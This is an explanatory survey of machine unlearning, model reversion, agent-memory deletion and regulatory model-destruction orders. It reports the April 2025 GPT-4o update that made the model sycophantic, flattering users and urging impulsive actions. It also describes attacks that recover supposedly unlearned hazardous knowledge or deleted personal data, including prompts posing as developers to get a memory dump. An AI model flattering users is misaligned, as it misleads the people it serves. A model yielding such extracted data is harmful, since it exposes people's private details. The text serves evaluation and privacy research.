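Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the test itself can add a lot to a model's score. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the remaining authors improved significantly. Facts about one invented author shouldn't help with another, so the model had probably picked up patterns in the way the questions were written. A relearning test on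 TOFU could therefore appear to revive knowledge that a model never had. Deeb and Roger ran a control for the birthdays, in which a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, where guessing gives 25%. The two methods with recovery rates below 35% had left the model fairly close to that level.

Even a prompt can supply answers. Some attacks use a program to search for a string of text that makes the model answer forgotten questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits. They produced such a string using a model that had memorized WMDP's biology questions. Adding it to the questions raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The estimate shows only that a string could hold the answers, and some of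 the gain may come from the multiple-choice format. In another test, an unlearned model given such a string scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

A test can also make a method look better than it is. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran a relearning attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge by 11 different methods. The version made with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the one made with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Unlearning had cut both models' accuracy by roughly half, so this was probably most of what they had lost. The versions made with gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, regained about one point at most. They recovered so little because gradient ascent had wrecked their general abilities, which a short retraining could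 not repair, and not because it had removed the knowledge more thoroughly. Three other methods also showed almost no recovery, because they had hardly made the model forget anything.

TRIAGE, their evaluation framework, separates these cases by measuring how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. If *F* is the list of average squared gradients on some text, then

shift = ‖*F* before − *F* after‖ / ‖*F* before‖

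Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift for the text to forget, related text to keep, and general text. RMU shifted the forget text by 7.1% and general text by 0.2%. Gradient ascent shifted the forget text by 4.2% and general text by 15.3%, a sign of collapse. DPO shifted related text by 17.8%, more than twice as much as the forget text, although the model's accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou use these shifts to decide which models need more testing, not as proof that knowledge is gone or that hidden damage exists.

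### When suppression is enough

How much it matters that a model still holds the address depends on what people can do with the model. Someone who uses the company's assistant can send it messages but can't retrain it, and usually can't read the probability of every possible token. Suppressing the address would be enough against this person if no message could draw it out. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they worry that resistance to clever prompts is difficult to measure and that testers have overestimated it. Gupta and colleagues' results support this worry, despite the doubts about scoring, because their attack used only messages. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model. Even if it keeps them private, its own next round of fine-tuning might bring the address back.

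Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping a model from disclosing something is valuable and often sufficient, but they object to calling it unlearning. They would reserve that term for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against the retrained reference, and use names such as suppression, editing or alignment for other goals. Their main argument is that training data can leave behind abilities as well as facts. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model then refuses those particular problems, it passes an output test, but it may still be better at mathematics because of the data. If the retrained reference lacks that improvement, a properly unlearned model must lack it too.

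Retraining a very large model just for comparison may be impractical, but Yoon and colleagues argue that a goal can be worth defining even if developers can't reach it. They say researchers can use a stand-in, such as a checkpoint from before the data was added, as long as they disclose it. The support company could get a good stand-in by repeating its fine-tuning without the address. But it could then use that model and skip the unlearning, so such references are mainly useful for checking a method before someone applies it where retraining is too expensive.

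Matching the reference may also not be what the customer wants, because a retrained model might make up a false address or have learned the right one from a record the company was entitled to keep. Yoon and colleagues consider both outcomes consistent with unlearning. If the customer wants the assistant never to state the address, the company might also need to suppress it.

Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a general term if researchers added qualifiers and tied each one to a stated guarantee. Researchers still don't seem close to agreeing on the terms. Ataee and Triantafillou follow others in using "untraining" for removing the influence of a specific forget set and reserving "unlearning" for removing a broader concept or behavior. This is nearly the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues propose.

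## Going back to an earlier version

The support company could instead return to a version of its model that never learned the address. Tests of an unlearned model can always miss something, but a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning contains nothing from the fine-tuning, harmful or useful.

| | Reversion | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Every change since a chosen saved version | The influence of a chosen forget set |
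| Precision | Restores the saved numbers exactly, but can't keep some later changes and drop others | Selective, but usually approximate in large models |
| Proof | The restored file matches the saved one | For exact methods, evidence about the procedure; for approximate ones, tests that may miss traces |
| Cost | Storing old versions, loading one, and redoing any later work worth keeping | Anything from a short training run to full retraining, plus testing |
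| Side effects | Later improvements disappear and old faults return | Related knowledge may suffer, and the target may be recoverable |

An engineer can check a reversion by comparing the restored file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash the company recorded when it saved the checkpoint. A match confirms that this is the right file, but an outsider still has to trust the company's training records about what data went into it.

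Reversion also lets a company undo a fault without knowing what caused it, as long as the company knows which saved version came before the fault.

### Checkpoints and adapters

To restore a checkpoint, the company copies the saved weights to its servers and restarts the model. The model's behavior also depends on the system prompt and the surrounding software, so old weights combined with a prompt written for the newer model may behave in a way nobody has tested. To resume training, many programs also need their running averages of recent gradients, which they use to set the size of each training step. A checkpoint without these averages gives users the same answers as before, but further training from it will take a slightly different course.

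If the company put its fine-tuning into an adapter, it can go back without a separate checkpoint. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's adapter library, the original matrix, *W*₀, stays frozen during training, so the model returns to exactly *W*₀ once the server stops adding the adapter's update, *BA*. An engineer who also trained some ordinary weights, such as those for newly added tokens, has to restore them separately.

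Companies often merge an adapter into the model to avoid extra calculation on every reply. According to a course page by ApX Machine Learning, merging is typically irreversible unless someone has kept the original model and the adapter. Subtracting *BA* from the merged weights may not give *W*₀ back, because of rounding. According to a code comment quoted on GitHub, one adapter library merges 16-bit weights on an ordinary processor by converting them to 32 bits, adding the adapter, and converting the result back to 16 bits. If a computer kept only three significant digits, a weight of 0.996 plus a change of 0.0123 would round to 1.01, and subtracting the change would give 0.998.

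### Subtracting a training difference

Task arithmetic treats the effect of a training run as a list of numbers that an engineer can add or subtract. The list, called a task vector, is the difference between the weights after training and before it:

τ = *W*_after − *W*_before

Subtracting all of τ from the trained model just gives the starting model again. The technique is more useful when τ represents a single unwanted ability. An engineer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on examples of that ability, computes τ, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

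new *W* = *W*_before − λτ

If training on insults moves a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, then τ is 0.03, and subtracting it from 0.80 with λ = 1 gives a new weight of 0.77. This moves the model away from insults, to a set of weights that no earlier version had. A model trained without any insults would not necessarily have a weight of 0.77, so this is unlearning only in the loose sense.

The method can be fairly selective. *NegMerge* (2024) describes an early demonstration with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Subtracting the task vector for a set of car photos made CLIP worse at recognizing those cars without reducing its overall accuracy on ImageNet. But the result depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings, and an engineer has to find a suitable λ for each run. *NegMerge* therefore combines several runs with different settings and keeps a weight's change only if all the runs moved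 that weight in the same direction. According to *SoK*, subtraction should in theory work well when the ability being removed is unrelated to the abilities being kept or contradicts them.

One address in a batch of support records is neither. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, point out that the effects of training on two sets of data together do not simply add up, so there is no ready-made "address part" to subtract. (Kuo and colleagues could subtract one client exactly because they had trained on each client separately, from the same base.) Tang and colleagues instead estimate which part of the combined change to take out. For each layer, they find a few directions that account for most of the layer's input on the forget set, and do the same for the retain set. They then choose the subtraction τ_F that minimizes

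‖(τ − τ_F)*P*_F‖² + λ‖τ_F*P*_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

Multiplying by *P*_F keeps only the part of a change that acts along the forget set's directions, and *P*_R does the same for the retain set. The first term therefore penalizes any effect left on forget inputs, the second penalizes damage to retain inputs, and the last keeps the subtraction small.

How much this removes depends on the overlap between the two sets. Suppose each set has only one direction, λ is 4, and the last term is negligible. The formula then removes a share 1/(1 + 4*c*²) of the change along the forget direction, where *c* is the overlap. It removes all of that change when *c* is 0, half when *c* is 0.5, and a fifth when *c* is 1.

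Tang and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers that had to forget a whole category. It beat a method of similar speed by up to about 24% on a score that balances forgetting against retention. They also ran a preliminary study on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They designed the method to remove categories, groups and behaviors, and they say it can't remove a random selection of individual records because those have no directions of their own. A record containing 14 Mill Lane is probably too similar to the company's other records to have its own direction.

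Later training makes subtraction even less reliable. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, bad data moves it to 1.5, and a safety update then moves it to 2.0, the value at which the model refuses properly. Subtracting the bad data's 0.5 leaves the weight at 1.5, halfway between its original value and the value it needs. If the company had run the safety update on the clean model, the update would have moved the weight from 1.0 to 2.0.

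### A fault found in week 4

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint at the end of every week. At the end of week 1, the assistant correctly tells customers that they have 30 days to request a refund. In week 2, engineers train it on a faulty batch of records that gives the limit as 90 days. In week 3, a safety update teaches it not to reveal one customer's details to another. In week 4, staff notice the false refund promises.

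| Option in week 4 | The 90-day error | The safety update | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load week 3's checkpoint | Stays | Stays | Nothing, but it doesn't help |
| Load week 1's checkpoint | Gone | Gone | Some other protection for customers' details |
| Load week 1's checkpoint and repeat the safety training | Gone, if the safety data don't repeat it | Learned again | A training run and new tests |
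| Detach week 2's adapter, if each update has its own | Its direct effect is gone | Stays, but engineers trained it with the other adapter in place | Tests of a new combination |
| Subtract week 2's change from the current weights | Weaker or gone | May be damaged | Checkpoints from weeks 1 and 2, and tests |
| Unlearn the faulty batch | Weaker, perhaps recoverable | Mostly stays, if the retain set covers it | The faulty records, and recovery tests |
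| Restore week 1's system prompt | Stays, because it is in the weights | Stays | Nothing, but it doesn't help |

Repeating the safety training from week 1's checkpoint looks like the best choice if the company still has the data. It is worth one more training run to be certain that the new model learned nothing from the faulty batch. Until that model is ready, the company could keep using the current one and state the 30-day limit in its system prompt. This would only suppress the error, but it would leave the safety update in place.

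### Reversals at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI used a similar sequence in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

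The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On May 2, days after the rollback, OpenAI still called this an early assessment. The rollback let OpenAI undo the damage before it was sure of the cause, but users presumably also lost whatever was good in the update.

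Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked positive. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. After the rollback, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but kept working on training and prompts to reduce sycophancy further.

A system prompt is easier to revert because it is ordinary text, so engineers can remove one line and leave the rest. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make a wordy new model briefer. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about quality, engineers ran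 a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One test linked the added line to a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

Finding the right change to reverse was harder than reversing it. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, a change it reversed on April 7, and had introduced a bug that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so even in plain text, the effect of a line can depend on the text around it.

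Publishing a prompt lets outsiders find bad instructions in it. In February 2025, users of X noticed that the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

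### What going back cannot reach

Reverting a model can't remove anything it learned before its oldest available checkpoint. If someone's address was in the pretraining data, for example, a company that downloaded the base model has no earlier version to load.

The fault may also have spread to other models. Suppose that in week 3 the company had its faulty assistant write thousands of sample replies, then trained a smaller, cheaper model on them for its phone line. The smaller model learned the 90-day limit from those replies and stores it in its own weights, so restoring the large model doesn't correct the smaller one. The company has to revert the smaller model too, and delete the sample replies before someone uses them for training again. Reverting the models also doesn't cancel the refund promises that customers have already received.

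If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that other people downloaded. If it supplied the model to another business, it can tell that business about the problem. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion considers a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data and passed it to another company with the data still inside. Depending on the circumstances, the developer may have to notify the other company of an erasure. The other company is responsible for the lawfulness of its own use. Authorities should consider whether it checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement.

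### When a backup restores deleted data

Restoring an earlier version can also undo a removal. Suppose that in week 5 the company fulfills the customer's erasure request by unlearning the address from the weights and deleting the note from the assistant's memory. In week 6 a server fails, and an engineer restores everything from week 4's backup, which puts the address back in both places. Nobody is likely to notice, because the company's records show the request as complete.

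Xu and colleagues call such copies "restorative" state. Under their criterion, a system passes only if it does well on tests and someone has inspected it to confirm that the source record is gone and that replicas can no longer restore it. If a required inspection hasn't been done, the claim of removal is unsupported.

The company could keep a log of completed erasures outside the backup and apply it after every restoration, before customers can use the system. The log would need to identify records by something like an account number, since including the address would create another copy of it. Applying the log to notes, documents and snapshots of an agent's memory means deleting them again. For weights, the company has to repeat the unlearning and the tests, because it is starting from a different version of the model.

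It could also destroy every checkpoint that contains the address, as SISA requires for the affected shard. But then it couldn't return to those versions if a later update went wrong. A fixed retention period would be a compromise, but the address would stay in storage until the last affected checkpoint expired. The log should include safety updates too, since restoring an old checkpoint also brings back any dangerous behavior engineers have since corrected.

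### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can demand the destruction of every model built with unlawfully obtained data, which is more drastic than reverting to an earlier version. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made such demands for several years. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to the agency's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data about Facebook users.

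In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy, within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app. The company also had 30 days to destroy the photos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts.

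The phrase "in whole or in part" means that nobody has to measure how much a photo influenced a model, which is the hardest question in unlearning. As proof of deletion, the FTC required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, and this could include a copy of a model it otherwise had to delete. It had to list what it was keeping and why, and confirm its destruction within 30 days of the obligation ending.

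CyberScoop reported that the FTC used the remedy more often in 2023, including in a proposed settlement with an education technology company over children's data. Experts told the outlet that the remedy deters businesses because losing a model is so costly.

European authorities have a similar power but must use it proportionately. According to the EDPB's opinion, they may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. They should weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the developer could remedy the infringement by retraining. A developer that destroys a model and retrains it on lawful data alone ends up with the retrained reference, so an order like this can amount to requiring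 exact unlearning through full retraining.

In January 2025 South Korea's data-protection authority, the PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. In 2018 another payment company, Kakao Pay, had supplied data about 16 million of its users, without their consent, to help build the model. It later sent data about some 40 million users every day for almost five years. The PIPC said destroying the model would address the root cause of the violations. It fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.2 million. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties, according to Edaily.

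In the United States, support for the remedy has weakened. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC is to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). In March 2026 the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of the "more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might abandon the remedy.

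On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. OkCupid and its owner agreed not to misrepresent their privacy policies. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted 3 million photos and the models it had trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had criticized the settlement, that it had deleted the models. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Some could have been in use for more than a decade, and deleting them doesn't undo any identifications they made.

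## Wiping an agent's memory

The support company also has to remove the address from its assistant's own notes. A single note is much easier to erase than a change to the weights, because an engineer can find the note and delete all of it. But an assistant with a memory keeps copying and condensing what it has stored, so several records may contain the address by the time the customer asks for erasure.

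### One address in five places

Suppose on Monday the customer types, "Please send the new router to 14 Mill Lane." The software saves a transcript of the conversation, and the assistant writes the memory record "Customer lives at 14 Mill Lane." That night a scheduled program condenses the day's records into the summary "Router on its way to 14 Mill Lane; billing complaint settled." For both the record and the summary, the software computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It puts the embeddings in a search index so it can find stored text that resembles a later question. When the customer asks on Tuesday where the router is going, the assistant gives the address, and the software caches the reply for reuse.

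If the company deletes only the memory record, the other four places still need work:

| Place | What it still holds | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The customer's original message | Delete or redact the message |
| Daily summary | The address, beside the billing complaint | Write the summary again from the remaining records |
| Search index | Embeddings of the deleted record and the old summary | Remove the first, recompute the second, and check what searches return |
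| Cache | A complete reply with the address | Clear it, then ask the same question again |

Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases where information is deleted in one place but still exposed in another. Their rule also requires the company to deal with copies made from other copies, such as a customer profile that a program builds from the daily summaries, and with anything that could restore the address, including backups and any program that would recreate the record. For example, if the nightly program reads the transcripts again, it could write the deleted address back into memory the same evening.

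To find everything this rule requires it to remove, the company needs a log of which records went into each summary. Without one, it can't claim that its list is complete. The address may also have influenced saved memories that don't contain it. For example, the assistant might have worked out from the address that this customer's parcels should go through the north depot and saved that as a routing rule, which would keep directing deliveries after every copy of the address was deleted. To detect such a rule, the company could replay the assistant's history without the address and compare its decisions with the original ones.

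### How much survives in summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deleted secret survives in a summary. They planted invented codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in long chat histories, and a program condensed each session into key facts. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an assistant that repeated one exactly had almost certainly read it from memory. After deleting a code, the researchers asked the assistant for it directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and posed as developers requesting a memory dump. They calculated the share of codes repeated exactly from the original messages and from the summaries, and used the higher share as the residue score.

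Deleting only the original messages left a residue of 0.21 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Deleting nothing also gave 0.21 with Gemma, so the deletion had no detectable effect on the summaries. Three more thorough methods brought the residue to zero on both models: rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every store, and replacing the code everywhere with a redaction mark.

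Xu and colleagues describe the same audit with slightly different results. They report a residue of 0.20 and 0.22 after deleting only the originals, but say that rewriting the summaries only about halved it, to 0.11 and 0.10. As in the paper, a full purge or redaction left none. The two accounts may draw on different versions of the paper. Until someone settles the difference, a company that rewrites its summaries should also search them for the deleted text.

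The residue was only about a fifth because condensing the messages had already dropped most of the codes. Before any deletion, the researchers could extract 73% of the codes from Gemma when its memory held full messages, and 29% when it held key facts. Summarizing therefore reduced leakage, but it also created the copies that the deletion missed. When the memory held only full messages, deleting them left no residue.

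The deletion test used just 50 chat histories. It counted only exact copies, so an assistant that described the customer's home as "the fourteenth house on the lane by the mill" would have scored zero.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, added a negative control by setting up each assistant twice, with and without a secret code, and putting both versions through the same deletion. A single question then recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of names and codes. The assistants that had never received the codes produced none of them. The high recovery rate is unsurprising because the summaries in this test were word-for-word copies of the records.

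An address could survive a company's search for "14 Mill Lane" if one note contained the street and another the house number. In a second experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of each code in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. The complete code appeared nowhere, but three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model produced the whole code, although most replies still revealed the other two parts.

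Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on a deleted record stopped the deleted information from being recovered. This relied on a complete log of each summary's sources, which a real system may not have. A filter that stopped the assistant from saving the exact code again also worked as intended, but it couldn't remove copies already in memory.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a test can miss an obvious leak. When they asked for replies in a format that their scoring program did not read, two models scored zero, although about three quarters of the replies in one set contained the code.

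### Facts that other records imply

Even if a company finds and deletes every copy of a fact, the remaining information may be enough to work it out. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets into fictional conversations that averaged 2,893 messages and ran for one to three months. For each secret, about eight messages together imply it without stating it. A language model worked out 96% to 99% of the secrets when given all of these messages, but none when given only the most useful message for each secret.

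Their condition for forgetting uses *D* for the messages that state the secret outright and *X* for the messages deleted. A sufficient set, *S*, is a group of other messages that implies the secret and has no message to spare. The deletion succeeds if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set *S*

In other words, it must remove every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it.

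In one of their cases, a company has hired a firm called Arden Advisory, which belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer (CFO). An employee who told the assistant this now asks it to forget. After the assistant deletes that message, anyone who wants to work out the secret needs four facts, and seven ordinary messages supply them:

| Fact needed | Messages that supply it |
|---|---|
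| The company hired Arden | 1 (a contract), 2 (a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden) |
| Nina Shah owns Arden | 3 (an official filing), 4 (a letter from Nina as owner) |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | 5 (a dinner they are hosting), 6 (a booking for their anniversary) |
| Ravi Shah is the CFO | 2 (the same note), 7 (a staff list) |

One message from each row is enough to reveal the secret. Messages 2, 3 and 5 together reveal it, as do 1, 4, 6 and 7, and there are eight such combinations. Deleting messages 1 and 3 doesn't protect the secret, because 2, 4 and 5 remain. Deleting 1 and 2 empties the first row and breaks all eight combinations.

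Finding such a pair is hard. The researchers had the assistant search its memory for the 20 messages most similar to the employee's request, and a language model then chose ten of them to delete. Only messages 1 and 3 were among the 20. The model deleted both, and the secret survived. With 30 candidates, message 2 was also included, but the model kept it, apparently because it looked like a routine note about hiring. With 50, the model deleted messages 5 and 6, which emptied the third row. Many of the closer matches were irrelevant, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel.

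Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four language models. To check whether secrets could still be recovered after deletion, they gave the model every surviving record that came from the evidence and asked a multiple-choice question. The model could decline to answer, and a secret counted as recoverable only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders. When only the statement of the secret was deleted, 85% to 99% of secrets remained recoverable. After ten further deletions, chosen by a language model from 20 candidates, 39% to 76% were still recoverable.

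Ten deletions per secret would have been enough, since breaking all the combinations takes three on average and never more than five. But the 20 candidates contained only about half of the relevant messages. In one setup, deleting 20 messages instead of ten lowered recovery by just 1.4 percentage points and removed about ten more unrelated messages per secret. Choosing ten messages from 60 candidates lowered recovery by 12.5 points.

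The assistants' own answers made deletion look more successful than it was. In the simplest design, which stores each message separately, an assistant using its normal search could answer questions about only 8% to 11% of the secrets after the ten deletions, but the memory still held enough information to answer questions about 41% to 46%. The search missed the same kind of evidence when choosing what to delete and again when answering the question. Someone who worded the question differently, or who could read the memory directly, might find what it missed.

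These percentages don't show how often real memories contain such trails, because the researchers built one for every secret. The deletion methods were also basic. Following names from one message to the next could have found a pair of messages whose deletion would break the Arden trail, but nobody has tested this.

A model can also infer deleted facts from photos that remain in memory. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of deleted facts from memory systems that really deleted their records, and 17% from a system that kept everything and was only instructed to forget. But a model could work out 18.3% of deleted facts from text that the user had chosen to keep, and 12.0% from photos attached to other facts. Without any photos, it recovered none on the same questions. One user deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water, but the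 remaining photos included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast. Deleting photos with related content as well cut the 12.0% to 2.0%, but also removed 21% of the photos that were supposed to stay.

Researchers disagree on whether such inferences mean a deletion has failed. Wang and Zhang count any reconstruction from the same user's data as a failure. Xu and colleagues include independent facts related to the target only if the request covers them. The support company may have good reasons to keep a delivery receipt that hints at where the customer lives. It should therefore tell the customer whether it is promising to delete records of the address or to make the address impossible to work out, which is much harder.

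### Deletion in five commercial assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the deletion controls available to ordinary users. In June and July 2026, they used free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The accounts belonged to two invented people, who discussed everyday tasks and revealed 83 kinds of personal detail, such as income, illnesses and family history. The researchers chose unusual values for these details so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

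They tested each assistant with all its memory available, after deleting the chat history, and after deleting both the chat history and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours after deleting because some providers say deletion takes time. The table gives the share of replies that disclosed the requested detail after both the chat history and the saved memories were deleted.

| Assistant | Direct questions | Indirect prompts | Average of all tests |
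|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

A direct prompt was a question about whether the assistant remembered a particular detail. An indirect prompt might be a request for a task that needed the detail, or a claim that the user urgently needed it. The first two columns cover accounts where the assistant had learned the details in ordinary conversation. The average also includes accounts where it had learned them in a second style of conversation.

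Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants leaked. They report 0% for Gemini, but only for direct questions after ordinary conversation. Gemini disclosed some details in each of the other three tests, and its average was 3.7%. The option to delete all of Gemini's memories was unavailable, so the researchers deleted only its chat history. Its figures therefore do not measure the same thing as the others.

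The evidence against Claude is fairly weak. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 500, so Claude's rates of 0.3% and 0.6% could be grading errors, although it reached 5.0% in one test. The audit also did not test accounts that had never received the details, which would have shown how many an assistant could guess. Guessing can hardly explain ChatGPT's 26.7%, because the leaks included specific events such as the approval of a work visa.

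Deleting the saved memories had uneven effects. After ordinary conversation, it lowered ChatGPT's rate on direct questions from 35.0% to 26.7%, but Copilot's only from 24.8% to 23.8%. After the second style of conversation, deletion cut Copilot's rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining details came from a summary or a cache, or whether deletion needed more than 48 hours. The companies may have changed their products since July.

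Users could not see everything they might want to delete. After ordinary conversation, with saved memories still in place, direct questions revealed more of the 83 details than the memory lists shown to users did, by an average of 21 percentage points. Gemini's and Copilot's lists showed none of the details. In a separate test with memory switched on, Gemini emailed the requested detail to an outside recipient 31.9% of the time, and users can't delete it from that person's inbox.

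### Clearing the memory and the weights together

Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that learned an address in fine-tuning could still produce it after the wipe. The assistant might then save the address as a new note.

Information can also return from memory to a model that has unlearned it. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), negative preference optimization lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about the forget set from 49.8% to 27.0%. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Restoring the assistant's persistent memory gave it access to some of that knowledge again.

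Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this return of information "backflow". Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), clears the memory first and then changes the weights:

1. It adds the target records to a blocklist, so that searches skip them immediately.
2. It follows a graph of which records produced which summaries and other notes, and removes the items that depend only on the targets.
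3. It deletes the records and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
4. It trains the model to forget the same information.

The order matters because a model that could still retrieve the address during training might learn it again.

Step 2 can leave some of the target's information in memory. SBU's formal definition requires removing everything derived from a target, but its procedure keeps items that other records also support. Monday's summary covers both the router and the billing complaint, so the procedure might keep it with the address still in it. Rebuilding the summary from the remaining records, as Saleh and colleagues did, would keep the complaint and remove the address.

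For the weights, SBU minimizes

loss = retain loss + λ*T*² × KL(current model ‖ untrained model)

The second term measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from those of a network with random weights, which doesn't favor the right answer. λ sets this term's strength, and *T* is a temperature that evens out the probabilities when above 1. The random network is a different target from the retrained reference, which would guess a plausible street.

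Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) reports that searches of the memory found the target items 100% of the time before deletion and 0% afterwards. For the weights, Xu and colleagues report that with 100 items to forget, the score on a test for whether an item had been in the training data fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on other questions rose from 91.0% to 92.5%. But the model still answered 73.0% of the questions it was supposed to forget. These were medical exam questions, so it may have answered many of them from general medical knowledge. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the targeted material could show how much of that material the model retained.

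## Changes to the weights that are never stored

The company also makes changes to the weights that it wants to keep, such as a safety update or the unlearning of the address. Even when the training goes well, such a change may never reach the model that customers use. The training program may not have written it to a file, the server may load a different file, or the weights may be stored with too little precision to preserve it. Most of these failures produce no error message.

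### A run that stops between saves

A training program changes the weights in working memory and writes them to disk only at intervals. If it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 4,700, the newest checkpoint is from step 4,000, and the changes made in the last 700 steps are lost. A crash at a random moment loses half an interval on average, which is 500 steps in this example.

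Saving more often takes more storage. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. Adam, the usual training method, also keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint that stores the weights and both averages at 32 bits takes up 84 GB. Some researchers save only once, at the end. For *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) trained each model for two to three hours and turned off intermediate checkpoints to save disk space, so they would have lost the whole run if it had crashed in the last minute.

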